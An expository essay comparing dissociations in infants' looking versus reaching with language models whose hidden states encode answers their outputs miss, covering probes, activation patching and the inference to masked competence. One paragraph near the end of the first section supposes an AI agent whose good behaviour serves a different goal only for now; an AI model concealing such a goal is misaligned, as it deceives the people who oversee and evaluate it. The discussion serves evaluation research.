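# When a system's internal states and its outputs disagree: dissociations as evidence of masked competence in infants and language models

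## Competence, performance and the two kinds of measurement

In psychology, a dissociation is success on one measure of an ability and failure on another. Developmental psychologists have long argued over whether a young child's failure in such cases means that the ability is missing or that something else stops the child from showing it. Researchers who study language models now argue over the same question when models have similar gaps.

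When infants of about four months watch a hinged screen swing up and over toward a box, hiding it, they look longer if the screen passes through the space where the box should be than if it stops at the box. Many psychologists interpret the longer looking as a sign that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there. Yet infants of that age do not search for a toy under a cloth after seeing someone cover it, and even at nine months they make odd errors when they search. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a continuing controversy over the origins of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight.

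In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but the model was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine with the same designation. The researchers had also trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, and it ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom. The internal states contained information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the model's most likely answer did not reflect it.

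### Competence and what a task demands

The vocabulary for both cases comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. People who know English well still make false starts and change plan in mid-sentence, because memory limits and distraction also affect what they say. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker free of such limits. Chomsky added that speakers may be wrong about their own knowledge, so their reports do not settle what they know. Linguists therefore have to infer the underlying system of rules from performance.

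Psychologists have since broadened "competence" to cover whatever a person or animal knows or can do in principle. Applying the term to machines takes some care, since it is unclear whether a language model knows anything in the sense that people do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids this problem by defining competence without reference to knowledge. In the paper, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance and competence can differ in both directions, since a student may do well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic.

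Other definitions are in use, and the choice affects what counts as competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical account of a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried", which leaves open what trying means for a language model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity. If a model's internal states contain the right answer but no part of the model ever uses it, those states explain nothing the model can do, so they are not competence in Firestone's sense. They are not a capability in the other sense either, unless the model would answer correctly under some conditions.

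A task demand is anything a test requires other than the competence it is meant to measure. To find a toy under a cloth, an infant must represent the hidden toy, but must also plan and carry out a reach. Older children may fail a test because they misunderstand the question, or because they have to hold several things in mind or hold back a tempting response. Hu and Frank (2024) note in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand, but they distinguish demands from difficulty. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the same sums in a story changes the task demands but not the arithmetic. Reducing the demands therefore makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic without making the arithmetic easier.

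Task demands can affect language models too. For example, a base model, which has only learned to continue text, may be unable to reply in the format that a psychological test requires and yet assign higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Millière and Rathkopf count such a requirement as an auxiliary demand if it worsens performance and is conceptually independent of the competence being tested. On their view, stating which of two sentences is better English is independent of being sensitive to grammar. They also warn that a step people find trivial may not be trivial for a model. One such step is counting positions in a scrambled alphabet, and researchers disagree over whether a model that fails at it in an analogy puzzle therefore lacks analogical reasoning.

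*Competence and performance revised* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, disputes the assumption made so far that extra demands always just hide a competence that is already complete. It divides performance factors into two kinds. Synchronic factors affect only whether a child can show a competence at a given time, while diachronic factors also affect how the competence develops. The article's example is children's understanding of other minds. A child may fail a test of this understanding by misjudging the point of an adult's question, but the habits of inference behind that mistake also govern what the child attends to and learns from in conversation, and so help build the understanding being tested.

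If handling and searching for objects teaches infants about objects, an infant who cannot yet search may lack part of the competence as well as the ability to show it. A language model's weights (the numbers that training sets) are usually fixed by the time anyone tests it, so an awkward question format is a synchronic obstacle, meaning that it can affect performance during the test but not the underlying competence. But practice with a format during training can change the model's internal states as well as its answers.

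### From text to hidden states to the next word

A language model repeatedly computes a probability for every word that might come next in a text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains this to non-experts using the text "The Colosseum is in the city of".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, never at later ones. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary and the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Rome" should get a high one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the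 text, and runs the model again to get the next. An answer of several tokens therefore has a probability that is a product,

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. "Volvo Buses" can have a tiny probability in this sense whatever the hidden states contain.

With open models, researchers can save any hidden state along the way. A readout is a method for extracting information from hidden states, and the commonest is the probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden states carry information about the country a landmark stands in. She runs a few hundred sentences about landmarks through the model, saves the hidden state $h$ from one layer each time, and labels each sentence "Italy" or "elsewhere". Then she fits a small classifier,

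$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the Italian landmarks and close to 0 for the others. The language model itself does not change. If $p$ then comes out right for landmarks outside the training set, the hidden states contain information about the country, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. (A lens is a readout that needs no such training in its simplest form: it applies the model's own final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer.)

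*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe will detect this information as readily as any other. To test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes one common form of this intervention, activation patching, as a way to find which representations play a causal role in prediction.

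The landmark experiment takes three runs. The researcher first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves a hidden state from one layer and position. Next, she runs the same sentence about the Colosseum and notes that the model favours "Rome". She then reruns the Colosseum sentence with the saved state swapped in at the matching layer and position. If the model now favours "Paris", that hidden state was enough to change the answer in this sentence. If it still favours "Rome", the information that separates the two cases was elsewhere, or at least the model did not depend on that one copy of it.

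The analogy between infants and language models is imperfect here because looking, like reaching, is a performance, while a hidden state is not. Looking demands less than reaching, but the infant still has to stay attentive and remember what the screen hid. The model only has to process the text, and the researcher does everything else. This removes most of the demands on the model, but it also leaves more room for the researcher's tools to create the success.

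It is also unclear which measurement should represent competence in a model, and researchers have debated whether the distinction between competence and performance is useful for AI systems at all. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that if the distinction is drawn, it is natural to treat the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words as competence and its behaviour in response to a prompt as performance. Work on hidden states looks further inside the model and treats those same probabilities as part of the output. A claim that "the output" contradicts the hidden states is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the output is a printed answer or a set of probabilities.

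### The inference to masked competence

A wrong answer alone does not show whether a model lacks competence or fails to express it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) studies questions set in a fictional world where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A model that answers as though smoking caused cancer is wrong by the terms of the question. Its hidden states may not encode this premise, or they may encode it while the model answers from common sense. A right answer is also ambiguous, since a model can produce one without the matching internal signal.

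An argument that a competence is present but masked goes roughly like this:

1. The system succeeds on measure A.
2. The system fails on measure B.
3. A and B measure the same competence.
4. B demands something that A does not, and this extra demand is not part of the competence.
5. So the system has the competence, and the extra demand of B masks it.

Step 1 depends on evidence that the success belongs to the system. A flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy reflects its own training more than the language model. Choosing the best-scoring layer after testing many also inflates the result. Similarly, a difference in infants' looking may be a chance fluctuation in one small group rather than a reliable effect.

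Bad scoring can invalidate step 2. For example, a grader that accepts only "Volvo Buses" will mark "Volvo" wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also note that a model's answer may change with how the question is phrased and how tokens are picked, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of failure.

Much of the dispute about infants is over step 3. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists rival explanations of longer looking: infants may look longer because they have expectations about physical objects, or because of features of the display alone. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded* mentions leaner explanations that appeal to perceptual preferences and biases. If one of these is correct, looking time in that experiment does not measure knowledge about hidden objects, and there is no dissociation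 to explain. For language models, the same step fails if the probe picks up something merely correlated with the right answer, or information that the model never uses. The Volvo case raises a subtler problem, because the classifier ranks candidates that the researchers supply, while the model has to produce an answer itself. The scores alone do not show whether recognising an answer and producing it draw on the same competence.

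Step 4 fails if the supposed extra is really part of the competence. For instance, someone might hold that knowing a fact includes being able to use it when asked, so that failing to use it is a gap in the knowledge itself. Step 4 also fails if A demands as much as B in some less obvious way.

Even if all four steps are granted, the conclusion does not strictly follow. B may impose an extra demand that the system meets easily, and the failure may have another cause. The usual way to check is to remove the demand and see whether the system succeeds. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* applies this reasoning to older children, who give wrong answers to questions about a person whose belief is true. On one account, the children understand belief but are confused by a question with such a trivial answer, so they should succeed once the question has a sensible point. On the rival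 account, they lack the concept of belief and use a simpler rule, so making the question more natural should not be enough. The debate continues, and *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* is a 2026 reply to a critic.

A change that removes a demand can also remove the need for the competence or add a new clue. Hu and Frank note that offering a fixed set of answers, a standard way to lighten a task, can introduce artefacts through the choice of answers. The numbered argument also omits the possibility that the internal representation is strong enough for A but too weak for B. In that case, "present but masked" and "absent" are both poor descriptions.

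So this is an inference to the best explanation, and it can be wrong in either direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it anthropomorphism to read human-like tendencies into a model too easily, and borrows the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for dismissing a capacity because it does not show itself in a human way. Researchers risk anthropomorphism when they interpret a probe result and anthropodenial when they interpret a wrong printed answer.

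The general remedy is what psychologists call converging operations, two or more measurement procedures chosen so that together they rule out explanations that each alone leaves open. *Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990) discusses this strategy for infants, who cannot report what they perceive.

The remedy matters most when researchers cannot check the answer independently. They can check who builds the B58 or where the toy is, but they have no independent record of what an AI agent, a model that takes actions as well as producing text, is trying to achieve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have that goal but lack the skill, while an agent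 that behaves well may have a different goal that good behaviour happens to serve for now. Hidden states might help distinguish these cases, but every step of the argument above is harder to check when "success" no longer means agreement with a known fact. If an agent's actions fit one goal and its hidden states suggest another, which goal should an observer attribute to it, and why?

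## How infants succeed by looking and fail by reaching

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested what infants know about hidden objects by hiding toys from them. Infants younger than about nine months do not try to lift a cloth that covers an attractive toy, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that, for a young infant, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight and starts existing again when it reappears.

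Piaget knew of earlier behaviour that seemed to count against this. As Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman recount in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), he saw infants in their first month look away from an object and then back at it. From about four months, infants who lost sight of a moving object looked for it further along its path. He thought these infants were only continuing or repeating an action they had already begun. He credited infants with a concept of lasting objects once they tried several ways of getting something back, such as lifting a cushion, pulling it aside or groping behind it when a ball had rolled there.

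### The A-not-B error

Infants of 8 to 12 months have begun to search for hidden objects but still make the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, and the infant finds it there, once or several times. The experimenter then hides the toy at a second place, B, while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for A again. Longo and Bertenthal (2006) count this error among the most consistently replicable findings in developmental psychology. Some infants make it even when the toy is under a transparent cover.

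Dunn and Bremner, in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, report a correct search rate of about 80 to 90% on the A trials of the standard procedure. They also describe an experiment in which 81% of infants made the A-not-B error on B trials when the experimenter smiled and talked to them in the usual way. Guessing between two places would produce about 50% errors, so these infants did worse than chance.

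The error depends heavily on how long the infant has to wait before reaching. Eight-month-olds tend to search at A after 3 seconds and at random after 6. The developmental neuroscientist Adele Diamond, in the commentary *Understanding the A-not-B Error* (1998), reports that infants making the error stopped when she shortened the wait by only 2 or 3 seconds, and made it again when she restored the longer wait. The number of earlier successes at A matters less. Infants are about as likely to err after one trial at A as after three, though eight or more trials make them keep reaching to A for longer.

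Piaget devised the task to study object permanence, but it is now one of the most widely used indicators of early executive function, according to the review *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*. Executive function refers to the control processes that include keeping information in mind and holding back a habitual response.

### Looking at impossible events

A looking-time experiment requires the infant only to watch. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman wanted a test that an infant could not pass by continuing an earlier action. They based their swinging-screen experiment on the principle that one solid object cannot pass through another. They tested 21 infants, whose average age was five months and twelve days. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a display.

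The experiment began with habituation, in which the same event is repeated until the infant loses interest. The screen swung away from the infant through a half circle and back, with nothing behind it. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and the trials continued until looking time over three trials in a row had fallen to half its level on the first three. This took about seven trials on average.

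The researchers then stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rotated 120 degrees, stopped at the hidden box, and swung back. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees and swung back to reveal the box undamaged.

The experimenters staged the impossible event with a one-way mirror. They could switch the lights to replace the display containing the box with an otherwise identical one without it, while the screen hid the difference.

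The infants had just grown tired of the full swing, so if they did not take the hidden box into account, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new to them. If they expected the box to stop the screen, they should have looked longer at the full swing. Two observers, who could not see the display and did not know the order of events, recorded when each infant was looking. The parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

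The infants looked longer at the impossible event, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand. To test whether they just liked big movements, the researchers showed the same swings to another 22 infants with the box to the side, out of the screen's path. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials only.

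Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, tested younger infants with a version of this method. A hidden platform lowered the box out of the screen's way, and infants in the control condition saw the screen move with no box present. The infants of four and a half months again looked longer at the impossible event. Those of about three and a half months showed no overall difference, but when Baillargeon examined their looking times, she noticed that the infants who had habituated quickly, in six or seven trials, looked longer at the impossible event, while the slower ones did not.

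Dividing a group after seeing the data can easily produce false patterns. Baillargeon therefore ran another experiment with 24 new infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box and the same dividing line between fast and slow. She found the same pattern. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

| Age and display | Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box | 12 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
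| 4½ months, no box | 12 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, fast habituators | 9 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, slow habituators | 11 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy, fast habituators | 12 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy, slow habituators | 12 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The repetition makes the finding in fast habituators more credible. But the slow habituators, about half of the youngest infants, showed no sign of expecting the screen to stop, and it is hard to know why. They had already watched for longer and were fussier during the test, so they may have been tired. Later summaries often say that infants pass at three and a half months, without mentioning that about half did not.

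In a related 1992 experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues, four-month-olds saw an object fall behind a screen and come to rest on the floor of a stage. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor, dropped the object again and removed the screen. The infants looked longer when the object lay on the floor beneath the shelf than when it lay on the shelf. In another of the 1992 experiments, infants as young as two and a half months watched a ball roll behind a panel, then saw that it had stopped against a wall. The experimenters then put a second wall in the ball's path. Shutts, Keen and Spelke (2006) report in *Object boundaries influence toddlers' performance in a search task* that infants looked longer when the ball turned up at its old resting place, beyond the new wall, than when it had stopped in front of the new wall. A control group saw the same final positions after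 physically consistent events and showed no such preference.

In both of Spelke's experiments the impossible outcome left the object where the infants had seen it before, so a liking for new positions would have worked against the result. (A liking for familiar ones would not, and critics such as Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argue that novelty and familiarity can produce differences in looking without any surprise at the impossible.)

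Infants seem sensitive to hidden objects by three and a half months in looking-time studies and by five to six months when they reach for objects in the dark, but they do not search behind or under a cover until about eight months (Shinskey, 2002). Reaching is therefore not always late, although Baillargeon and colleagues point out that infants who reach in the dark may be finishing a movement they began before the lights went out.

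### The same hiding problem with and without search

The tasks with a swinging screen and a toy under a cloth differ in many ways besides the response they require. A fairer comparison keeps the hiding problem the same and changes only what the infant has to do.

In *Evidence of Location Memory in 8-Month-Old Infants in a Nonsearch AB Task* (Baillargeon and Graber, 1988), eight-month-olds saw an object standing on one of two placemats, and then screens slid in front of both. After 15 seconds, a hand reached behind one screen and came out holding the object. The infants looked longer when the hand had reached behind the wrong screen. Infants of the same age search in the wrong place or at random after delays of only 3 to 6 seconds, so Baillargeon and Graber concluded that their memory for the object's location was far better than their searching suggested. *Location memory in healthy preterm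 and full term infants* (Wilcox, Nadel and Rosser, 1996) describes a later study of this kind, in which eight-month-olds still looked longer at the wrong outcome after a 70-second delay.

Diamond objects that neither study tested the A-not-B error, which occurs when the hiding place changes from A to B. Baillargeon's laboratory had never reported trials with that change, and infants usually succeed on A trials even when they have to search. The two experiments do suggest that infants tolerate longer delays when they only have to watch, since Diamond and others have seen nine- and ten-month-olds make some errors even at A after 3 to 7 seconds. But the experiments do not show infants succeeding by looking on the trials where they typically fail by reaching.

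Ahmed and Ruffman (1998), in *Why do infants make A not B errors in a search task*, included the change of hiding place that the 1988 study lacked. In four experiments with infants of 8 to 12 months, they used both search tasks and a looking version in which an experimenter hid a toy at A, moved it to B and, after a delay, retrieved it from A or B. The infants looked longer when the toy came out of A, where it could not have been. They did so after delays at which infants made the A-not-B error when searching, and also after 15 seconds. This is much better evidence of a dissociation than the 1988 study. Apart from the response, the two versions still differ in that the looking version does not require the infant to have found the toy at A first.

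Diamond also points out that researchers hold the two measures to different standards. They compare reaching on A trials with perfect performance, but looking with chance. A group that chose correctly seven times out of ten could therefore count as failing by reaching and as succeeding by looking. This may explain part of the apparent gap on A trials and at long delays, but not the A-not-B error itself, since reaching to the wrong place four times out of five is worse than chance.

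Some experiments record where the infant looks for the toy instead of how long it looks at an outcome. Their results are less consistent. Dunn and Bremner describe a study by Hofstadter and Reznick in which infants who reached on B trials made errors, while infants who watched an experimenter retrieve the toy looked to the correct place. Diamond had seen infants look at B and then reach to A. But Smith and colleagues found that infants generally looked where they reached, and Bell and Adams found no significant difference between comparable looking and reaching versions of the task.

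The result from Bell and Adams is hard to interpret because their task was unusually difficult. They kept switching the hiding place, and infants succeeded on only about 55% of the trials without a switch. When performance is so close to chance, a real difference between two measures is hard to detect.

Matthews, Ellis and Nelson (1996), in *Development of Preterm and Full-Term Infant Ability on AB, Recall Memory*, followed 10 preterm and 10 full-term infants from 28 to 60 weeks of age, testing each on reaching and non-reaching versions of the task. With age counted from conception, the preterm infants tolerated longer delays than the full-term infants on both versions. With age counted from birth, the groups did not differ on either. The group comparison was therefore the same on both versions, as expected if they depend on a shared ability. This could happen even if one version were much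 easier, so the result does not rule out a gap between each infant's performance on the two versions.

Dunn and Bremner recorded when 48 nine-month-olds looked up at the experimenter during the search task. Earlier studies had found that infants do this more often after an unexpected outcome. From the pattern of these looks, Dunn and Bremner concluded that infants expect to find the toy where they search. If so, an infant who reaches to A may believe at that moment that the toy is there, even if the same infant's looking time in another task suggests otherwise.

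### Toddlers and the hidden barrier

The disagreement between looking and reaching continues even after children search well. By two years, children can solve Piaget's hardest search tasks, but they still fail when they have to work out where a moving object has stopped.

*Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned Spelke's shelf experiment into a search task. Two-year-olds saw a ball drop behind a screen three times and land on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter then added a shelf, put one cup on it and another below it, replaced the screen and dropped the ball again. After the screen was removed, the child chose a cup. Only 12 of 30 children chose the upper cup, where the ball had to be. In a comparison group that saw no ball fall and could only guess, 25 of 30 chose the upper cup, probably because it was easier to reach. The children who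 saw the ball fall and chose the lower cup had gone against this strong preference.

Another 30 two-year-olds had the shelf in place from the start, saw the ball land on it three times, and then chose the upper cup 80% of the time. This suggests that they were searching where they had last seen the ball land. That cannot be the full explanation, because two-year-olds also failed in an experiment where they had no earlier landing place to return to. Performance improved abruptly with age, and at two and a half, 14 of 15 children chose correctly on the test that most two-year-olds had failed.

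Berthier and colleagues introduced a harder version in 2000, and Keen and Shutts (2007) describe it in *Object and event representation in toddlers*. A ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with four doors and stops against a barrier. The top of the barrier sticks up above the screen, so the child can see which door to open. Before the test, the children watched the ball stop at the barrier with no screen in the way, watched it again with all the doors open, and practised opening the doors. They searched eagerly and stopped when they found the ball, so they evidently understood the game.

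In the study by Berthier and colleagues, no two-year-old did better than chance, and only 3 of 16 children aged two and a half did. Children usually solve the task at about three. In a 2003 experiment, Mash and colleagues let children watch the ball come to rest against the barrier before lowering the screen, so the children didn't have to reason about solid objects. Even then, only 2 of 18 two-year-olds and 7 of 18 children aged two and a half did better than chance. Keen and her colleagues also tried putting flashing red lights on the barrier and using a ball that hit it with an audible clunk. Neither raised scores by more than a few percentage points.

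Children did better when part of the hidden object stayed visible. Shutts and colleagues used two doors and a toy car with a pompom on a tall antenna, so the pompom could be seen above the screen. Sixteen two-year-olds chose the right door 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a shorter antenna brought the pompom down to a window in the door, a new group nearly always chose correctly. Children who could see only the barrier through the window did no better than chance.

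### The same children on both measures

*Looking and search measures of object knowledge in preschool children* (Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias, 2003) tested whether children know about the barrier when they only have to watch. The same children did a looking task and a search task, at two and a half and at three years. In the looking task, an experimenter rolled the ball behind the screen and then opened the doors on either side of the barrier at once. The ball was on the near side, where it should have stopped, in half of the test trials, and on the far side, as though it had gone through the barrier, in the other half. The search task came second, so by then the children had extra experience with the apparatus.

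The researchers report that all children looked significantly longer at the impossible outcomes, though this may mean both age groups rather than every child. Most of the three-year-olds then searched successfully, but significantly fewer of the younger children did. Boys searched better than girls, which nobody had predicted. Search performance was not associated with the looking measures.

Keen and Shutts explain a flaw in the looking result. The ball always rolled from the same direction, so the children had seen it many times on one side of the barrier and hardly ever on the other. The impossible outcome was therefore also the less familiar one, and children may have looked longer at it for that reason alone.

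In 2006 Mash and colleagues fixed this with a ramp that could tilt either way, and tested two-year-olds, the age group that almost always fails to search correctly. A puppet opened one of the doors and, on the four test trials, found no ball. The children looked longer when the puppet had opened the correct door, so they seem to have expected the ball to be there. The screen then rose to show the ball either where it belonged or beyond the barrier, and looking times did not differ. Keen and Shutts suggest that the children had already learned from the empty doorway that something was wrong. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the second comparison most resembled the infant experiments. The evidence that two-year-olds anticipate the ball's position therefore comes mainly from the first comparison.

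Looking and search scores can correlate only if children differ on both measures. If nearly all the children in the 2003 study passed the looking test, their looking scores varied little, so the study could have found no association even if looking and searching draw on the same knowledge.

Suppose that 38 of 40 children pass a looking test and 20 pass a search test. Suppose also that searching really does require the knowledge that looking measures, so that both children who fail the looking test fail the search as well. The correlation between passing one test and passing the other is then as high as it can be, given how many pass each:

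$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_S\,(1-p_L)}{p_L\,(1-p_S)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.23,$$

where $p_L$ is the proportion who pass the looking test and $p_S$ the smaller proportion who pass the search test. Even if the tests were unrelated, both of the children who failed the looking test would be among the 20 who failed the search about one time in four. No researcher could detect the dependence from such a sample, although in this example it is complete.

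Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring how much longer each child looked at the impossible outcome, since that varies even when every child passes. But looking times are noisy. In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment, infants looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20.6. A difference calculated from a few trials is a rough measure of any one child, and random error in a measure pulls its correlations toward zero. There is also no strong reason to think that a child who looks longer knows more.

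The 2003 study shows that the sensitivity children reveal by looking is not enough for successful search, since many of the younger children had that sensitivity but did not search successfully. It also suggests that something else separates the children who find the ball from those who do not. Masked competence would produce this pattern if all the children knew where the ball was and only some could act on it. Two unrelated abilities, one of which develops later, would also produce it. The result therefore leaves open whether the two tasks measure the same thing.

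A better test needs children who differ in whether they look longer at the impossible event. About half of Baillargeon's youngest infants showed no such preference, but infants of that age do not search for hidden objects. A researcher would have to follow them for several months to see whether the ones who looked longer were the first to lift the cloth.

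## Why looking and reaching disagree

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the gap between looking and reaching. Infants may know a hidden toy is still there but lack a skill needed to retrieve it. Their representation of the toy may be strong enough to affect where they look but too weak to guide a reach. Their looking may depend on something simpler than knowing the toy still exists. Or they may just be responding to how new or familiar the display looks.

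### A missing skill

To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant has to remove the cloth and then grasp the toy. Psychologists call acting on one object to get another means-end behaviour. Diamond proposed in 1991 that infants of four or five months cannot yet organise such a sequence, though they can by about eight months. Baillargeon and her colleagues took a similar view. Spelke and von Hofsten (2001) describe a related possibility, that infants may see a hidden toy as something they cannot get, perhaps correctly, because the cover blocks the hand as well as the eye. On these accounts, infants can represent hidden objects from early on, but reach for them only once their ability to act has developed.

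Diamond explained the A-not-B error differently, proposing that infants cannot hold back a reach that has worked before. *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) lists several findings that do not fit this explanation. Infants make the error even if they have only watched someone hide and reveal the toy at A and have never reached there themselves. Some infants also reach to A while the toy is in plain view at B, but these errors may be random rather than a failure to hold back. When another experiment added a third place, infants who erred with a visible toy chose the third place as often as A. A habit of reaching may still contribute to the A-not-B error, but it cannot be the whole cause.

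One way to test the means-end account is to compare transparent and opaque covers, which take equal skill to remove. Five-month-olds retrieve toys from under transparent covers but not from under opaque ones. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the infants may be reaching straight for the toy and knocking the transparent cover aside by accident. A fair test needs a task in which reaching straight for the toy does not help.

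### Towels, buttons and drawbridges

Munakata and colleagues first taught twelve seven-month-olds to pull a towel to get a toy on its far end, out of reach. Parents could demonstrate, guide the infant's hands and cheer. Training ended when the infant had pulled in the toy within 20 seconds on two trials in a row, which took about nine minutes on average.

In the test, the experimenter drew the infant's attention to the toy and then placed a transparent or an opaque screen in front of it. The parent held the infant back until the screen was in place, so that the infant could not finish a movement begun while the toy was visible. On half of the 28 trials there was no toy, which showed how often infants pulled the towel for its own sake.

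With the transparent screen, infants completed the pull on 73% of toy trials and 33% of trials without a toy. With the opaque screen, the figures were 46% and 36%. So a toy raised the rate by 40 percentage points when infants could see it but by only 10 when they could not, although the towel pull was the same. If they had known about the hidden toy and lacked only the means-end skill, the training should have closed most of this gap.

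The evidence from this experiment alone is modest. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and reported a probability of 0.03. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just outside the usual limit of 0.05. They also excluded another twelve infants, two who became upset and ten who did not learn to pull the towel. The means-end account is most plausible for infants who failed to learn, and the experiment says nothing about them. (Their failure may have had other causes. One infant would not pull in toys during training but quickly pulled in her bottle afterwards.)

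Two more experiments addressed objections. Baillargeon had suggested that infants might take the opaque screen for a solid wall blocking the toy. Infants might also need to see the toy coming closer to keep pulling. In the second experiment, infants therefore pressed a button that dropped a ledge, and the toy immediately slid down to them under the screen. The pattern was the same, again on a one-tailed test. But these infants had trained only with visible toys, and might not have realised that the button also worked for hidden ones. In the third experiment, infants learned to use the button without toys, with both screens equally, and then saw toys arrive from behind each screen. This experiment gave the clearest result of the three.

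The experiment also bears on the idea that infants are just less interested in toys they cannot see. With the opaque screen, they pressed the button on about half of the trials, whether or not there was a toy behind it. This was more often than when they could see that the ledge was empty, so they were willing to press.

Another objection, from Elizabeth Spelke, was that infants can ignore a transparent screen and so have one less thing to think about. In *Detecting Transparent Barriers*, Shinskey and Munakata (2001) answered it with a hinged screen that seven-month-olds had to pull down like a drawbridge to get the toy, so an infant who ignored the screen would fail. The table shows how often infants performed the required action in all four experiments.

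| Task | Infants | Transparent, toy | Transparent, no toy | Opaque, toy | Opaque, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 12 | 73% | 33% | 46% | 36% |
| Button | 12 | 54% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Button, equal training | 12 | 67% | 41% | 51% | 50% |
| Drawbridge | 16 | 82% | 44% | 51% | 39% |

Each experiment excluded as many infants as it kept, or nearly as many, but the same pattern appeared four times with three different actions. The small differences with the opaque screen in the towel and drawbridge tasks may be due to chance or to a weak sensitivity to the hidden toy.

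In 2002 Shinskey removed the means-end step by putting a ball in a bowl of water or milk, so that infants only had to reach in. Six-month-olds retrieved it on 83% of trials in water but 27% in milk, while ten-month-olds did about equally well in both. The younger infants were willing to touch the milk, and put a hand in it on 79% of trials. They also spent 40% of the time looking away from the bowl of milk, compared with 5% for the water. Finding a ball by touch may be harder than grasping one in view, but the infants didn't have to remove a cover or other obstacle to get it.

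Shinskey and Munakata conclude that a means-end deficit cannot be the only cause of failed searches. They do not deny that it contributes, and it may matter more before seven months. After all, the infants in the towel and button experiments needed training before they could attempt the task.

A defender of early knowledge can appeal to another limitation instead, such as poor memory or attention. Munakata and colleagues accept that such an account could fit the results. They object that the explanation then rests entirely on the limitation, while the theory describes only the knowledge and doesn't explain how the limitation goes away. It is reasonable to object that the theory is incomplete, but that isn't evidence that it is false.

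### One representation, two behaviours

Munakata and colleagues propose that knowledge of a hidden object is a matter of degree. When an object disappears, some of the brain activity that represented it continues, and experience makes this activity stronger and longer-lasting. A weak representation may be enough for an infant to expect the object to reappear, and therefore to look longer when it does not. Reaching may need a stronger representation, perhaps because it takes more effort or infants have had less practice at it.

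Martha Farah and her colleagues made a similar argument about some patients with brain damage, who can no longer recognise faces but relearn the correct names for faces faster than they learn incorrect ones. They suggested that the damage leaves a single, degraded representation, good enough for faster relearning but not for recognising a face outright.

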